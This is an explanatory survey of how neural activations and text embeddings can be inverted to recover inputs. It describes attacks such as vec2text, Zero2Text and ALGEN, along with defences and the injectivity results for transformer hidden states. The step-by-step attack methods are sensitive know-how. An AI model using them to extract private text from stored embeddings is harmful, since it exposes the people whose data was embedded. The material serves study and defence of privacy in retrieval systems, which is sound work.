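# Decoding neural network activations without access to the inputs that produced them

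## Activations, and what a decoder knows besides them

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many intermediate calculations. The lists of numbers these produce are called activations. Decoding an activation means recovering the input, or some fact about it, from those numbers without access to the input. Companies that store activations in search databases care whether this is possible because it could expose private data. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, want to decode activations to find out what a network has picked up from its input. Whether decoding works depends on the activations and on what else the decoder (a person or a program) has: a copy of the network, examples to learn from, or only a rough idea of what people usually write.

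### From a sentence to lists of numbers

Take the sentence "Maria left her keys in Lisbon." A language model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here that might give seven: the six words and the full stop. The model looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token and sends the seven vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two main parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, a rule that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write for layer ℓ as

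h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention module has made its addition. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value between two layers, at one token position, is a hidden state. In a 200-million-parameter model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a hidden state has 1,280 numbers, so a seven-token sentence produces 8,960 of them at every layer.

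The hidden state at "Lisbon" starts out as little more than the vector for that word. After a few layers, attention has added information from earlier positions, so the same 1,280 numbers may also reflect that somebody left something there and who did. In most text-generating models, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the hidden state at "Maria" cannot reflect anything about the keys. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

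Other networks, called encoders, produce a single vector for the whole text, called an embedding. Each encoder's embeddings have the same length whether the text is a phrase or a page. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tests three encoders, whose embeddings have 768, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers. Search systems store embeddings because texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Elaasar and Lopes note that the operators of these systems commonly assume that an embedding keeps the meaning of a text but loses the wording.

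### The inputs behind an activation

Inversion means recovering the input, or something close to it, from an activation or embedding. It can have more than one answer. If a network discards some detail, inputs that differ only in that detail produce the same activation, and no decoder can tell them apart. An activation's preimage is the set of inputs that produce that activation or nearly the same one.

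Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, took this set as the definition of what an activation contains. Suppose every sentence with John as its subject produced one and the same activation, and no other sentence did. The activation would then contain the fact that the subject is John, and nothing more. Real networks rarely give exactly equal activations for different inputs, so the definition needs a tolerance. For an activation z it is

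B = { x ∈ X : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε },

where X is the set of valid inputs, f(x) the activation that input x produces, D a measure of distance and ε a threshold that the researcher picks. In their study of counting, Huang and colleagues divided the ordinary distance by the length of z and set ε to 0.1.

For that study, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8". The final digit is the number of times the letter after the bar appears before the bar. The model got 99.53% of unseen strings right. There were too many possible strings to try them all, so the researchers trained a second network on activations paired with the strings that produced them. Given an activation, this network generates candidate strings, and they ran each candidate through the original model to check whether its activation was within the threshold.

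They then followed one string, in which the letter g occurs three times, through the model. In the first layer, after the attention module's addition at the g following the bar, the strings with nearby activations all had g as the query letter, but some contained three g's and others four. After the MLP's addition, only strings with a count of three remained within the threshold. In the second layer the count moved to the colon, where the preimage included strings with c or m as the query letter, as long as the count was three. The answer no longer depended on the letter, and the model had largely dropped it. A decoder given only the colon's activation could report the count with confidence but would mostly be guessing at the letter.

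Running each candidate through the model guarantees that it belongs to the preimage, but the second network may miss whole groups of inputs that also belong there, which makes the activation look more specific than it is. Huang and colleagues checked for this by enumerating inputs in one of their case studies. The set X contained only strings in the right format, so the researchers knew a good deal about the input before examining the activation. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) has since applied the same idea to models of up to 14 billion.

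### Side information

Everything a decoder has besides the activations is side information. From the most to the least, it may have:

1. The network's weights, the learned numbers that define its calculations. With these a decoder can run the network on any guess, compute how to change the guess so that its activation moves closer to the target, and trace what later layers do with the activation.
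2. Query access. The decoder can submit any input and see the activation that comes back, but cannot look inside. Customers of a commercial embedding service are in this position. So is the attacker whom Elaasar and Lopes assume, who has obtained some vectors and knows which encoder made them.
3. Paired data, a fixed collection of inputs with their activations. This is enough to train a decoding network, though not to test a fresh guess. Labels, which give one fact about each input in place of the input itself, are a thinner version of the same thing.
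4. Unpaired samples: typical inputs without their activations, or activations that another model produced from other texts.
5. Nothing but the vectors.

Each case in the following sections falls somewhere on this list. The order reflects which kinds of knowledge can be used to obtain others. Someone with the weights can query the model, queries produce pairs of inputs and activations, and discarding the record of which input goes with which activation leaves unpaired samples.

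Knowledge of typical inputs is still useful at every level of access, because even a decoder with query access has to decide what to try. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) points out that vec2text, which rebuilds a text by repeated guessing and correction, assumes both query access and a body of text resembling the victim's. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025), attackers without the target model's weights trained on one collection of general instructions and then tried to recover mental-health and coding prompts. The difference between the two kinds of text could make recovery worse.

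Early work on image networks used two different items on the list. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used the weights to adjust an image step by step until its activations matched the target, with a penalty for unnatural-looking pictures. They obtained several distinct images that were practically equivalent to the network. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, used pairs to train a second network to output the average of all the natural images that could have produced the activation. The resulting images were blurry, but even from high layers they kept colours and rough positions, which the earlier method had lost.

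Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted hand-designed image features computed from greyscale pictures. The reconstructions often had green grass and blue sky, although the features contained no colour information. The colours came from the training photographs. Some of the detail in a convincing reconstruction can therefore come from side information, and finding out which detail requires a separate check.

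### What a rotation hides

A small example shows how much the lower items on the list can leave undetermined. Suppose each activation in a network consists of two numbers. The first rises with how much a text is about food, and the second with how polite it is. A recipe gives (3, 1), and a thank-you note that mentions lunch gives (1, 2). Rotating every activation 90 degrees anticlockwise sends (x, y) to (−y, x), so the recipe moves to (−1, 3) and the note to (−2, 1).

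The distance between the two was √(2² + 1²) = √5 before the turn and is √(1² + 2²) = √5 after it. The angle between them is still 45 degrees. The turn preserves distances and angles for every pair of texts, so anyone who receives only the turned vectors can group similar texts as well as someone who has the originals. But the turn changes what the axes mean. The first number used to measure food and now measures rudeness, and the recipient can't tell this from the vectors alone.

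Unpaired samples may help if the cloud of points has an irregular shape. Suppose ordinary texts vary much more in how much they concern food than in how polite they are. A decoder given this fact can look for the food direction along the cloud's long axis. To tell which end means more food, it needs some further asymmetry, such as many texts bunched at one end and a few far out at the other. If the cloud were perfectly round, every angle would be equally possible. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) states more generally that samples without pairs reveal only distances and distributions, and that these determine the map between two models' activations only if the data have no symmetry. The paper argues that symmetric data are the exception. A unique answer is therefore likely to exist, though it may be hard to find.

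Pairs are far more informative. If the decoder learns that the text at (−1, 3) is the recipe, and can tell from the recipe that the original values were 3 for food and 1 for politeness, only a turn of 90 degrees fits. If mirror images are also possible, the decoder needs a second pair. According to *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), k pairs in general position determine a rotation in k dimensions. Averages and correlations from unpaired samples cannot determine the rotation once the data have equal spread in all directions.

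With the weights, the decoder needs no pairs at all. Say the network's next step multiplies the activation by the weights (1, 0), which picks out the first number and gives 3 for the recipe. If the turned network is to behave as before, its weights must turn too, to (0, 1), and the result is (−1)·0 + 3·1 = 3 again. In general, for an activation h, a rotation Q and reading weights W,

(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW,

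an identity that *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) applies to the layers of a transformer. A decoder who holds the turned weights sees that this step uses the second number. It can then follow the step to the model's output, and if a larger value there makes words like "flour" and "oven" more probable, the second number stands for food. Turning the hidden states does not change which word each output stands for, so the vocabulary gives the decoder a fixed reference.

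Transformers have this freedom in practice. Elhage and colleagues took a model whose normalisation step treats all directions alike and applied one random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The model's prediction error hardly changed. *ARO* (2026) adds the condition that the same rotation must apply to the token embeddings, every layer and the output matrix. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes, based on evidence from small models, that separately trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to such a rotation. If so, two models can hold the same information in coordinates that do not line up.

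The coordinates of a trained model are not entirely arbitrary, however. In large transformers, a few of them take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight. Such outliers might help a decoder line up two sets of axes, but the decoder could not use them to work out what any axis means.

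### Scores for text and scores for vectors

Exact match and BLEU compare a reconstructed text with the original. Exact match is the percentage of reconstructions identical to the original. Elaasar and Lopes ignore capitalization and surrounding spaces when they compute it. BLEU gives partial credit by measuring how many of the reconstruction's short word sequences, usually up to four words long, also occur in the original. It is often reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

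Cosine similarity and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) compare vectors. The cosine similarity of u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The recipe and the thank-you note score about 0.71 both before and after the turn, while the recipe's old vector and its new one score 0. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, define FVE for an activation h, its reconstruction ĥ and the average activation h̄ as

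FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E denotes the mean over many activations. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

A decoded text can have a high vector score and a low text score. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text whose activations point in the same direction as a given activation of Qwen3.6-27B. The best of 64 attempts reached an average cosine similarity of 0.87, measured after subtracting the mean activation, compared with 0.60 for the closest passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The training rewards any text that produces the right direction, so a text can score well while sharing almost no phrases with the original.

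### Decodable, used, true

Writers often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that someone can decode a fact from an activation, that the network uses the fact, and that a description of the activation is true. The first claim does not establish the second, and neither establishes the third.

Researchers usually show that information can be decoded from activations by training a probe, a small classifier, on some activations and testing it on new ones. To show that the network uses that information, they have to change the activation and see whether the output changes, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both methods on an image network that counts objects. In the final layers, a probe on the activation of an image patch containing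 one object predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy. Yet replacing that activation with one from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the replacement did change the answer, although probes there detected only weak traces of the count.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a similar gap in a language model. The expertise of the model's conversation partner was easiest to read at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect. It began to influence the output only near layer 36. These results come from one model and 28 base conversations.

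When a decoder describes an activation in words, a good reconstruction score does not show that the description is true. Statements about the original text can be checked against it, but there is no such reference for statements about what the network was computing. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports on a verbalizer, a language model that describes activations in words, whose training began with deliberately false descriptions. It was paired with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the words alone. By the end of training, a language-model judge rated 99.3% of the verbalizer's statements implausible, yet the rebuilt activations reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a pair that started from ordinary descriptions. One explanation the post offers is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token of the text correctly,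 which may have been most of what the second model needed.

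## Rebuilding a text from its embedding

An embedding gives a decoder much less data than hidden states, from which some methods can recover a prompt exactly. GTR-base, an open encoder built for search, turns any text into 768 numbers, whereas the seven tokens of the Lisbon sentence produced 8,960 at every layer of a small language model. Early attacks on embeddings recovered some of a text's words without their order, or produced a fluent sentence on roughly the same subject. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, which often recovered the original word for word. It had a BLEU score of 97.3 out of 100, compared with 1.0 on the same test passages for an earlier attack that wrote the text in a single pass.

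### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Vec2text treats inversion as a search. Given a target embedding e and an encoder φ, it looks for the text

x̂ = argmax_x cos(φ(x), e),

which is the text whose own embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the target. Nobody can try every text: with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10^143 texts of 32 tokens. Nor can the attacker calculate which change to a text would help, since Morris and colleagues assume query access and no weights. They trained two networks to narrow the search, an inverter and a corrector, each with about 235 million parameters. The attack then runs as follows:

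1. The inverter reads the target embedding and writes a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and receives its embedding, ê.
3. The attacker compares ê with the target by computing their cosine similarity and the difference e − ê.
4. The corrector reads the target, ê, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the similarity reaches 1, which the attacker takes as proof of success, or until the rounds run out.

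The corrector is a transformer that takes a sequence of vectors, one per token, so a small network first expands each of the three embeddings into 16 vectors. To train the corrector, the researchers ran the inverter on known texts, embedded its guesses and trained the corrector to produce the true text from each guess. The corrector was trained only on first guesses, but it can keep improving its own output for many rounds.

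Morris and colleagues used the method to rebuild a Wikipedia sentence giving the birth date (25 August 1954) and birthplace (Ebingen) of Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist. The first guess was "Nabo Gass (11 August 1974 in Erlangen, Germany) is an artist," which had a similarity of 0.85 to the target. The first correction raised the similarity to 0.99 and got the year and profession right, but it gave the day as the 18th and the town as "Egeland". The second correction fixed both errors, leaving only a missing comma in the date, which the third added.

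Most of the improvement comes from re-embedding each guess. A corrector that wasn't given the embedding of its latest guess got 4.2% of texts exactly right after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for one that was. The first guess matters little. Starting from random tokens, the method recovered 50.0% of texts exactly after 20 rounds, almost as many as when it started from the inverter's guess (51.6%).

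An attacker who can make many queries can use beam search to follow several guesses at once. With a beam of eight, the widest that Morris and colleagues tried, the corrector generates eight revisions of each of eight guesses, and the attacker keeps the eight whose embeddings are closest to the target. That can take 64 queries a round, or 3,200 over 50 rounds for a single text.

### The conditions behind the 92%

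With 50 rounds and beam search, vec2text recovered 92.0% of texts exactly. Without beam search it recovered 40.6%, and the inverter's first guess was never exactly right. The embeddings came from GTR-base and had no added noise. The researchers trained the inverter on 5 million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens and tested it on others from the same collection, cut to the same length.

Collecting and training on millions of pairs is fairly practical. At 2023 prices, embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens each through OpenAI's service cost $35, and training the slowest of the models took about two days on four graphics processors.

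Longer texts were much harder to recover exactly. Morris and colleagues trained one version of the attack on web passages of up to 32 tokens and another on passages of up to 128, both embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The first recovered 60.9% of its test passages exactly. The second, whose test passages averaged 81 tokens, recovered 8.0%. Part of this drop occurs because an exact match requires every token to be right. If each token had an independent 97% chance of being right, 38% of 32-token texts would be recovered exactly, but only 8% of 81-token texts. The embedding's size is also fixed, so a longer text leaves fewer numbers per token. The longer reconstructions still had a BLEU score of 55.0, which means that much of the wording survived.

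The exact-match rate can understate how much an attacker learns. Morris and colleagues attacked embeddings of de-identified hospital notes in which other researchers had put invented names in place of the patients' real ones. Vec2text reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly, but it recovered 89% of the full names. The inverter alone recovered 11% of them.

In principle, an unrelated text could have the same embedding as the original. Morris and colleagues saw very few reconstructions that came close to the target embedding while sharing little wording with the original. For short, ordinary texts, this may be because few texts besides the original and slight variants of it have that embedding. They also mention that the trained networks may have learned to avoid unrelated texts with the same embedding.

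### Replications and newer encoders

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) reproduced the 92% result under the original conditions, obtaining 94.0% on 1,000 passages with the released networks. For the passages averaging 81 tokens, they obtained 8.1%, compared with the original 8.0%. They did not train new networks, so their study confirms the measurement more than the training method.

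Results were less stable outside those conditions. The 32-token version for ada-002 was never released, so Seputis and Langerak ran the 128-token version on 32-token passages. It recovered 4.8% of them exactly, compared with 60.9% for the unreleased version. They concluded that the attack works best at the length it was trained on. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the same 128-token version scored a BLEU of 95.1 on Quora questions, which average 16 tokens. Truncation may have mattered as much as length, since the researchers had cut the passages off at the 32nd token, whereas the questions were complete texts.

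On other unfamiliar kinds of text, their scores were often lower than those first published. BLEU was 8.6 instead of 22.8 on biomedical articles and 57.7 instead of 80.7 on short news-related messages. They found from the original logs that some of the first tests had used as few as 90 texts and possibly a differently trained version of the attack. They also tried 3,000 leaked passwords, which have little grammar or meaning for a decoder to exploit. The ada-002 attack recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium and 4% of the hard.

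Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text on two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained a new inverter and corrector for each and attacked 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long. The percentages recovered exactly were:

| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
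| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The gap between these figures and the 92% reflects a change in the attack and is not evidence that newer encoders leak less. GTR-base, the encoder behind the 92%, gave 9.0% here on Wikipedia text. Elaasar and Lopes allowed five rounds of correction and no beam search. In the original experiments, leaving out beam search had cut exact recovery to less than half even with fifty rounds. Elaasar and Lopes also trained their networks on web passages of up to 128 tokens, so the test texts differed from the training texts in both kind and length. Their rule for an exact match was slightly looser too. Their figures therefore measure what a modest attack can do, and a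 more thorough one would probably recover more.

Part of the gap between the encoders in the table may reflect training, since the inverter for text-embedding-3-small was trained for about 137,000 steps and the one for GTR-base for about 34,000. The health-related texts were prompts that the researchers selected by keyword, not patient records. Many such prompts follow a standard pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, and a decoder that has learned the pattern needs little more from the embedding than the disease's name. Elaasar and Lopes did not test the decoder with shuffled or missing embeddings, which would have shown how much of the text it could supply on its own.

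### Attacks that need less

Vec2text needs a large set of text-embedding pairs for each encoder, and it must query that encoder for every text it tries to recover. The attacker must therefore know which encoder to query. *Embedding Inference Attack* describes a way to identify the encoder behind a search system that returns only documents, provided the documents are public and the encoder is on a list of known candidates. The attacker searches the same documents with each candidate and rules out any whose results differ from the system's. The search queries can even be strings of random letters.

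Some attacks don't need to query the encoder once the inverter is trained. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes one such inverter, which has 78 million trainable parameters and was trained on 2 million texts. Its accuracy was between 75% and 81% on three recent open encoders. These are not exact-match rates, and if they measure the share of tokens recovered, as accuracy figures for such models usually do, few long texts would be recovered perfectly.

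ZSInvert queries the encoder but needs no training. According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, an ordinary language model writes a rough candidate text, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it, keeping the versions whose embeddings move closer to the target. The same procedure works on any encoder the attacker can query, but it recovers a text's topic more reliably than its specific content. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that its texts were often hard to read and only loosely matched the original wording.

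*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) also starts without training data or leaked pairs. A small language model extends a sentence word by word, and the attacker's own encoder embeds each possible continuation. A linear map translates these embeddings into the coordinates of the victim's encoder, so that the attacker can compare them with the target embedding. The attacker queries the victim's encoder with only the most promising candidates, and uses each resulting pair of text and embedding to refit the map. To choose a continuation, the method adds the language model's score for it to its similarity with the target, and gives similarity more weight as the map becomes more accurate.

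On text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text reached a ROUGE-L score of about 26 for both web passages and medical abstracts. ROUGE-L, here on a scale of 0 to 100, is based on the length of the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Vec2text scored about 8 in the same test, but Kim and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 pairs, all from a different kind of text, while its inventors used millions. Zero2Text therefore better suits someone with few queries and no idea of the subject, but the test gives little evidence about which attack is better for someone who can train vec2text properly.

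Where the attacker cannot query the encoder but has some leaked pairs, ALGEN applies. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, first train a text generator on the embeddings of an encoder of their own, using 150,000 public texts. They then embed the leaked texts with that same encoder. This gives two matrices with one row per leaked text, E_V from the victim's encoder and E_A from the attacker's. The matrix W that best converts one into the other, in the sense of least squares, is

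W = (E_VᵀE_V)⁻¹E_VᵀE_A.

Multiplying a stolen embedding by W gives a vector that the attacker's generator can turn into text. No further training is necessary.

With a single leaked pair, ALGEN scored about 10 on ROUGE-L, barely above the 7 for random vectors. It scored above 20 with thirty pairs and between 38 and 46 with a thousand, depending on the encoder. The generator scored only 54 on embeddings from its own encoder, which need no alignment, so with a thousand pairs the generator limited the score more than the alignment did. ALGEN, too, did worse on unfamiliar text. For ada-002, it scored 41 on the kind of text its generator had learned from and 19 on web-search passages. Some output keeps the meaning but changes the language, so it fails on a word-matching score. For example, from the embedding of a French definition of an organic compound, an English-trained generator wrote "a chemical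 compound composed of carbon".

Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, likewise use leaked pairs and no queries. They attach a small adapter to a public encoder and train it on 8,000 pairs until its embeddings resemble the victim's. They can then embed any amount of other text with this imitation encoder to train a decoder. ROUGE-L scores were low, between 10 and 22. But in a test on hospital notes, the attack identified attributes such as age, sex and disease with 80% to 99% accuracy. Accuracy near 80% is less impressive for an attribute like sex, which guessing gets right about half the time, but the result shows that an attacker can learn sensitive facts from an embedding without recovering the wording.

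All these attacks require either queries to the victim's encoder or texts paired with its embeddings. Vec2vec, discussed below, is designed to need neither.

### Protecting stored embeddings

A search system must compare embeddings, and any defence that preserves those comparisons also preserves some information about the texts. The simplest defence adds random noise to every number in an embedding. Morris and colleagues tested this on GTR-base and measured search quality with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the top ten results put relevant documents first. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced search quality by about 2%, while vec2text's BLEU score fell to 13% of its earlier level. With ten times as much noise, search stopped working. On web-search passages, NDCG@10 was 0.647 without noise, 0.633 with the smaller amount and 0.000 with the larger amount.

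A small amount of noise harms inversion much more than search because the corrector works from the whole difference between two vectors, whereas a search depends only on the part of the noise that lies along the query's direction. GTR-base embeddings have length 1. Noise of 0.01 in each of 768 dimensions has a total length of about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, but the part along the query's direction is typically about 0.01. At the higher noise level, the total length is 2.8, nearly three times that of the embedding.

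The attack in that test was trained on clean embeddings. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who knows about the noise but can query the encoder only through an interface that adds it. Retraining vec2text on noisy embeddings does not work well, because the embeddings of the target and the guess now each contain separate noise. The noise in their difference has a length of about √2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39 and does not shrink as the guess improves, so the corrector eventually responds mostly to noise.

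Their remedy is to clean the embeddings first. Normally one would train a denoising network on noisy embeddings and their clean originals, but this attacker has no clean ones. Wang and colleagues instead use a result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate. For a noisy embedding y with d dimensions, noise of standard deviation σ and a denoiser h, the network learns to minimise

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²,

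where div h(y) measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. On average, this quantity equals the squared distance between the output and the clean embedding, even though the clean embedding appears nowhere in it. Suppose the denoiser simply returns its input. The first term is then 0 and div h(y) is d, which leaves 2dσ² − dσ² = dσ², exactly the average squared length of the noise that it failed to remove.

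The attacker needs to know σ but can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times. With the denoiser, BLEU scores were about two and a half times those of vec2text retrained on noisy embeddings. Those baseline scores were low, so the gain does not show that recovery returned to its level without noise. Many encoders are public, though, and an attacker who can run a clean copy would have the clean examples that Wang and colleagues worked without.

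Noise at this level barely affects cruder attacks. Chen and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 lowered ALGEN's ROUGE-L score on ada-002 from 38 to 36, in a test where random vectors scored 12. Noise of 0.05 lowered it to 21, but also made the embeddings much less useful for other tasks. The accuracy of a classifier that sorted pairs of sentences into three logical relations dropped from 74.5% to 49.5%.

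Rounding the numbers in an embedding is an alternative to adding noise that does less harm to retrieval. When Seputis and Langerak stored each number in 8 bits, vec2text's BLEU score fell from 59 to 19 on one collection of arguments and from 36 to 27 on Quora questions. Retrieval quality, measured by NDCG@10, changed by at most 0.005 on each of five collections. However, they tested only the released vec2text model and did not retrain it on rounded embeddings, an obvious next step for an attacker.

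Secret transformations keep the information in the embeddings but are meant to make it unreadable. The weakest one multiplies every embedding by the same secret number. Feng, Ma and colleagues point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) that an attacker can cancel this by rescaling every vector to length 1. A secret reordering of the coordinates is harder to undo. Like the rotation in the food-and-politeness example, it preserves every distance, so search works as before if the system reorders its queries the same way. Multiplying by a secret matrix T is more general but can distort distances.

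Leaked pairs of texts and stored embeddings defeat both defenses, reordering the coordinates and multiplying by a secret matrix. If the database stores eT in place of each embedding e, the least-squares step in ALGEN can find T⁻¹W instead of W, since eT·T⁻¹W = eW, without the attacker having to work out T separately. In tests by Chen and colleagues on ada-002, reordering lowered ALGEN's score from 38 to 34, and a secret matrix lowered it to 32. Classification accuracy fell from 74.5% to 72.0% and 64.5% respectively. They did not measure search quality or try vec2text. If an attacker has no pairs and can query only the original encoder, vec2text's correction loop should fail until the attacker finds a way to align the encoder's coordinate system with that of the stored vectors.

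Chen and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which calibrates the noise to make embeddings of similar texts hard to tell apart. With this defence, ALGEN scored between 11 and 13 on ROUGE-L, about the same as random vectors. That suggests the defence worked against ALGEN, although Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the defences works. They report that classification accuracy barely changed at the weakest privacy setting. Kim and colleagues, however, report that differential privacy does not stop Zero2Text, another attack.

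Feng and colleagues replace each document's embedding in the database with embeddings of several questions that the document could answer. A language model writes the questions, and the system records which document each belongs to. Search quality stayed close to that of an unprotected system, but the method requires generating the questions and storing several vectors per document. The researchers measured recovery with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of order. Vec2text scored 27 out of 100 on average against the original documents, and 34 when the attacker knew every detail of the defence. Inverting one of the stored vectors yields a question, which still reveals something about the document.

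Access control doesn't reduce search quality, because it leaves the vectors unchanged. Elaasar and Lopes recommend protecting and deleting stored embeddings under rules that suit the original text. Restricting queries to a private encoder would block ZSInvert, Zero2Text and the correction loop in vec2text, but not attacks that rely on leaked pairs. Queries to a public encoder can't be restricted. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of search systems attached to language models, also lists homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compare embeddings without decrypting them. None of the inversion experiments above tests access control, because each begins with an attacker who already has the vector.

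## Recovering an exact prompt from a model's hidden states

Someone who has a language model's weights and its hidden states at every position can often recover the prompt exactly, without the large set of examples that Vec2text needs to invert a single vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovered all 100 test prompts without error from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

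### Why two prompts almost never share a state

Let r(s; θ) be the last layer's hidden state at the final token of a prompt s, in a model with weights θ. Suppose someone draws the initial weights at random and trains the model for T steps, where T is any finite number. Then, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all prompts s and s′ up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. The proof makes four assumptions:

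- The model is a transformer in which information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. It has at least one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions) in every layer, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that near each point a power series describes it exactly. GELU, a common activation function, qualifies. ReLU, which has a kink at zero, does not.
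- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of gradient descent, on batches of any size, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The result holds even though parts of a transformer merge different vectors. Normalisation, for instance, gives practically the same output for a vector and its double. But there are only finitely many prompts, and two of them would end in the same state only if the weights lined up exactly.

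A toy model with one weight, w, shows how unlikely that is. Suppose the words Maria, left, her and keys are numbered 1 to 4, and the state at each position is the word's number plus w times the previous state. "Maria left her keys" then ends at 4 + 3w + 2w² + w³, and the scrambled "Maria keys left keys" ends at 4 + 2w + 4w² + w³. The difference is w(1 − 2w), which is zero only if w is 0 or ½. The 256 possible four-word prompts form 32,640 pairs, and each pair's difference is a polynomial with at most three roots, so only finitely many values of w give any two prompts the same final state. A w drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of those values.

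A real model has many weights, so the settings that make two prompts collide can form a surface instead of isolated points. Such a surface has measure zero, meaning that it has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The squared distance between the two prompts' representations, ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A single setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts differ in their last token, they switch off everything except that token's own vector and its position. If the prompts first differ earlier, they point an attention head at that position and copy its token to the end. Finitely many prompts give finitely many such surfaces, which together still have measure zero.

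If the weights start with a continuous distribution, training has probability zero of moving them onto one of these surfaces. A gradient step stretches and bends the space of weights but flattens it only at a set of points with measure zero, so the weights still have a continuous distribution after any number of steps.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proved a version for the states at every layer and pointed out a gap between the mathematics and practice. The proof treats weights as real numbers and updates as smooth. Gradient clipping and low-precision arithmetic, both common in training, fall outside it. For real models, then, the theorem gives a strong reason to expect no collisions but not a guarantee.

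Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts sampled from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code. They compared the final-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model. The models included three sizes of GPT-2, three of Google's Gemma 3 (up to 12 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4-mini. They found no collisions, using a threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. For GPT-2 Small and the smallest Gemma 3, the researchers also took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each prompt, one at a time, and compared the results. By their count, they compared more than 343 billion pairs per model this way and again found no collisions.

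These tests cover a tiny fraction of all prompts, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. The searches would have found collisions if they were common, but the proof is better evidence against rare ones.

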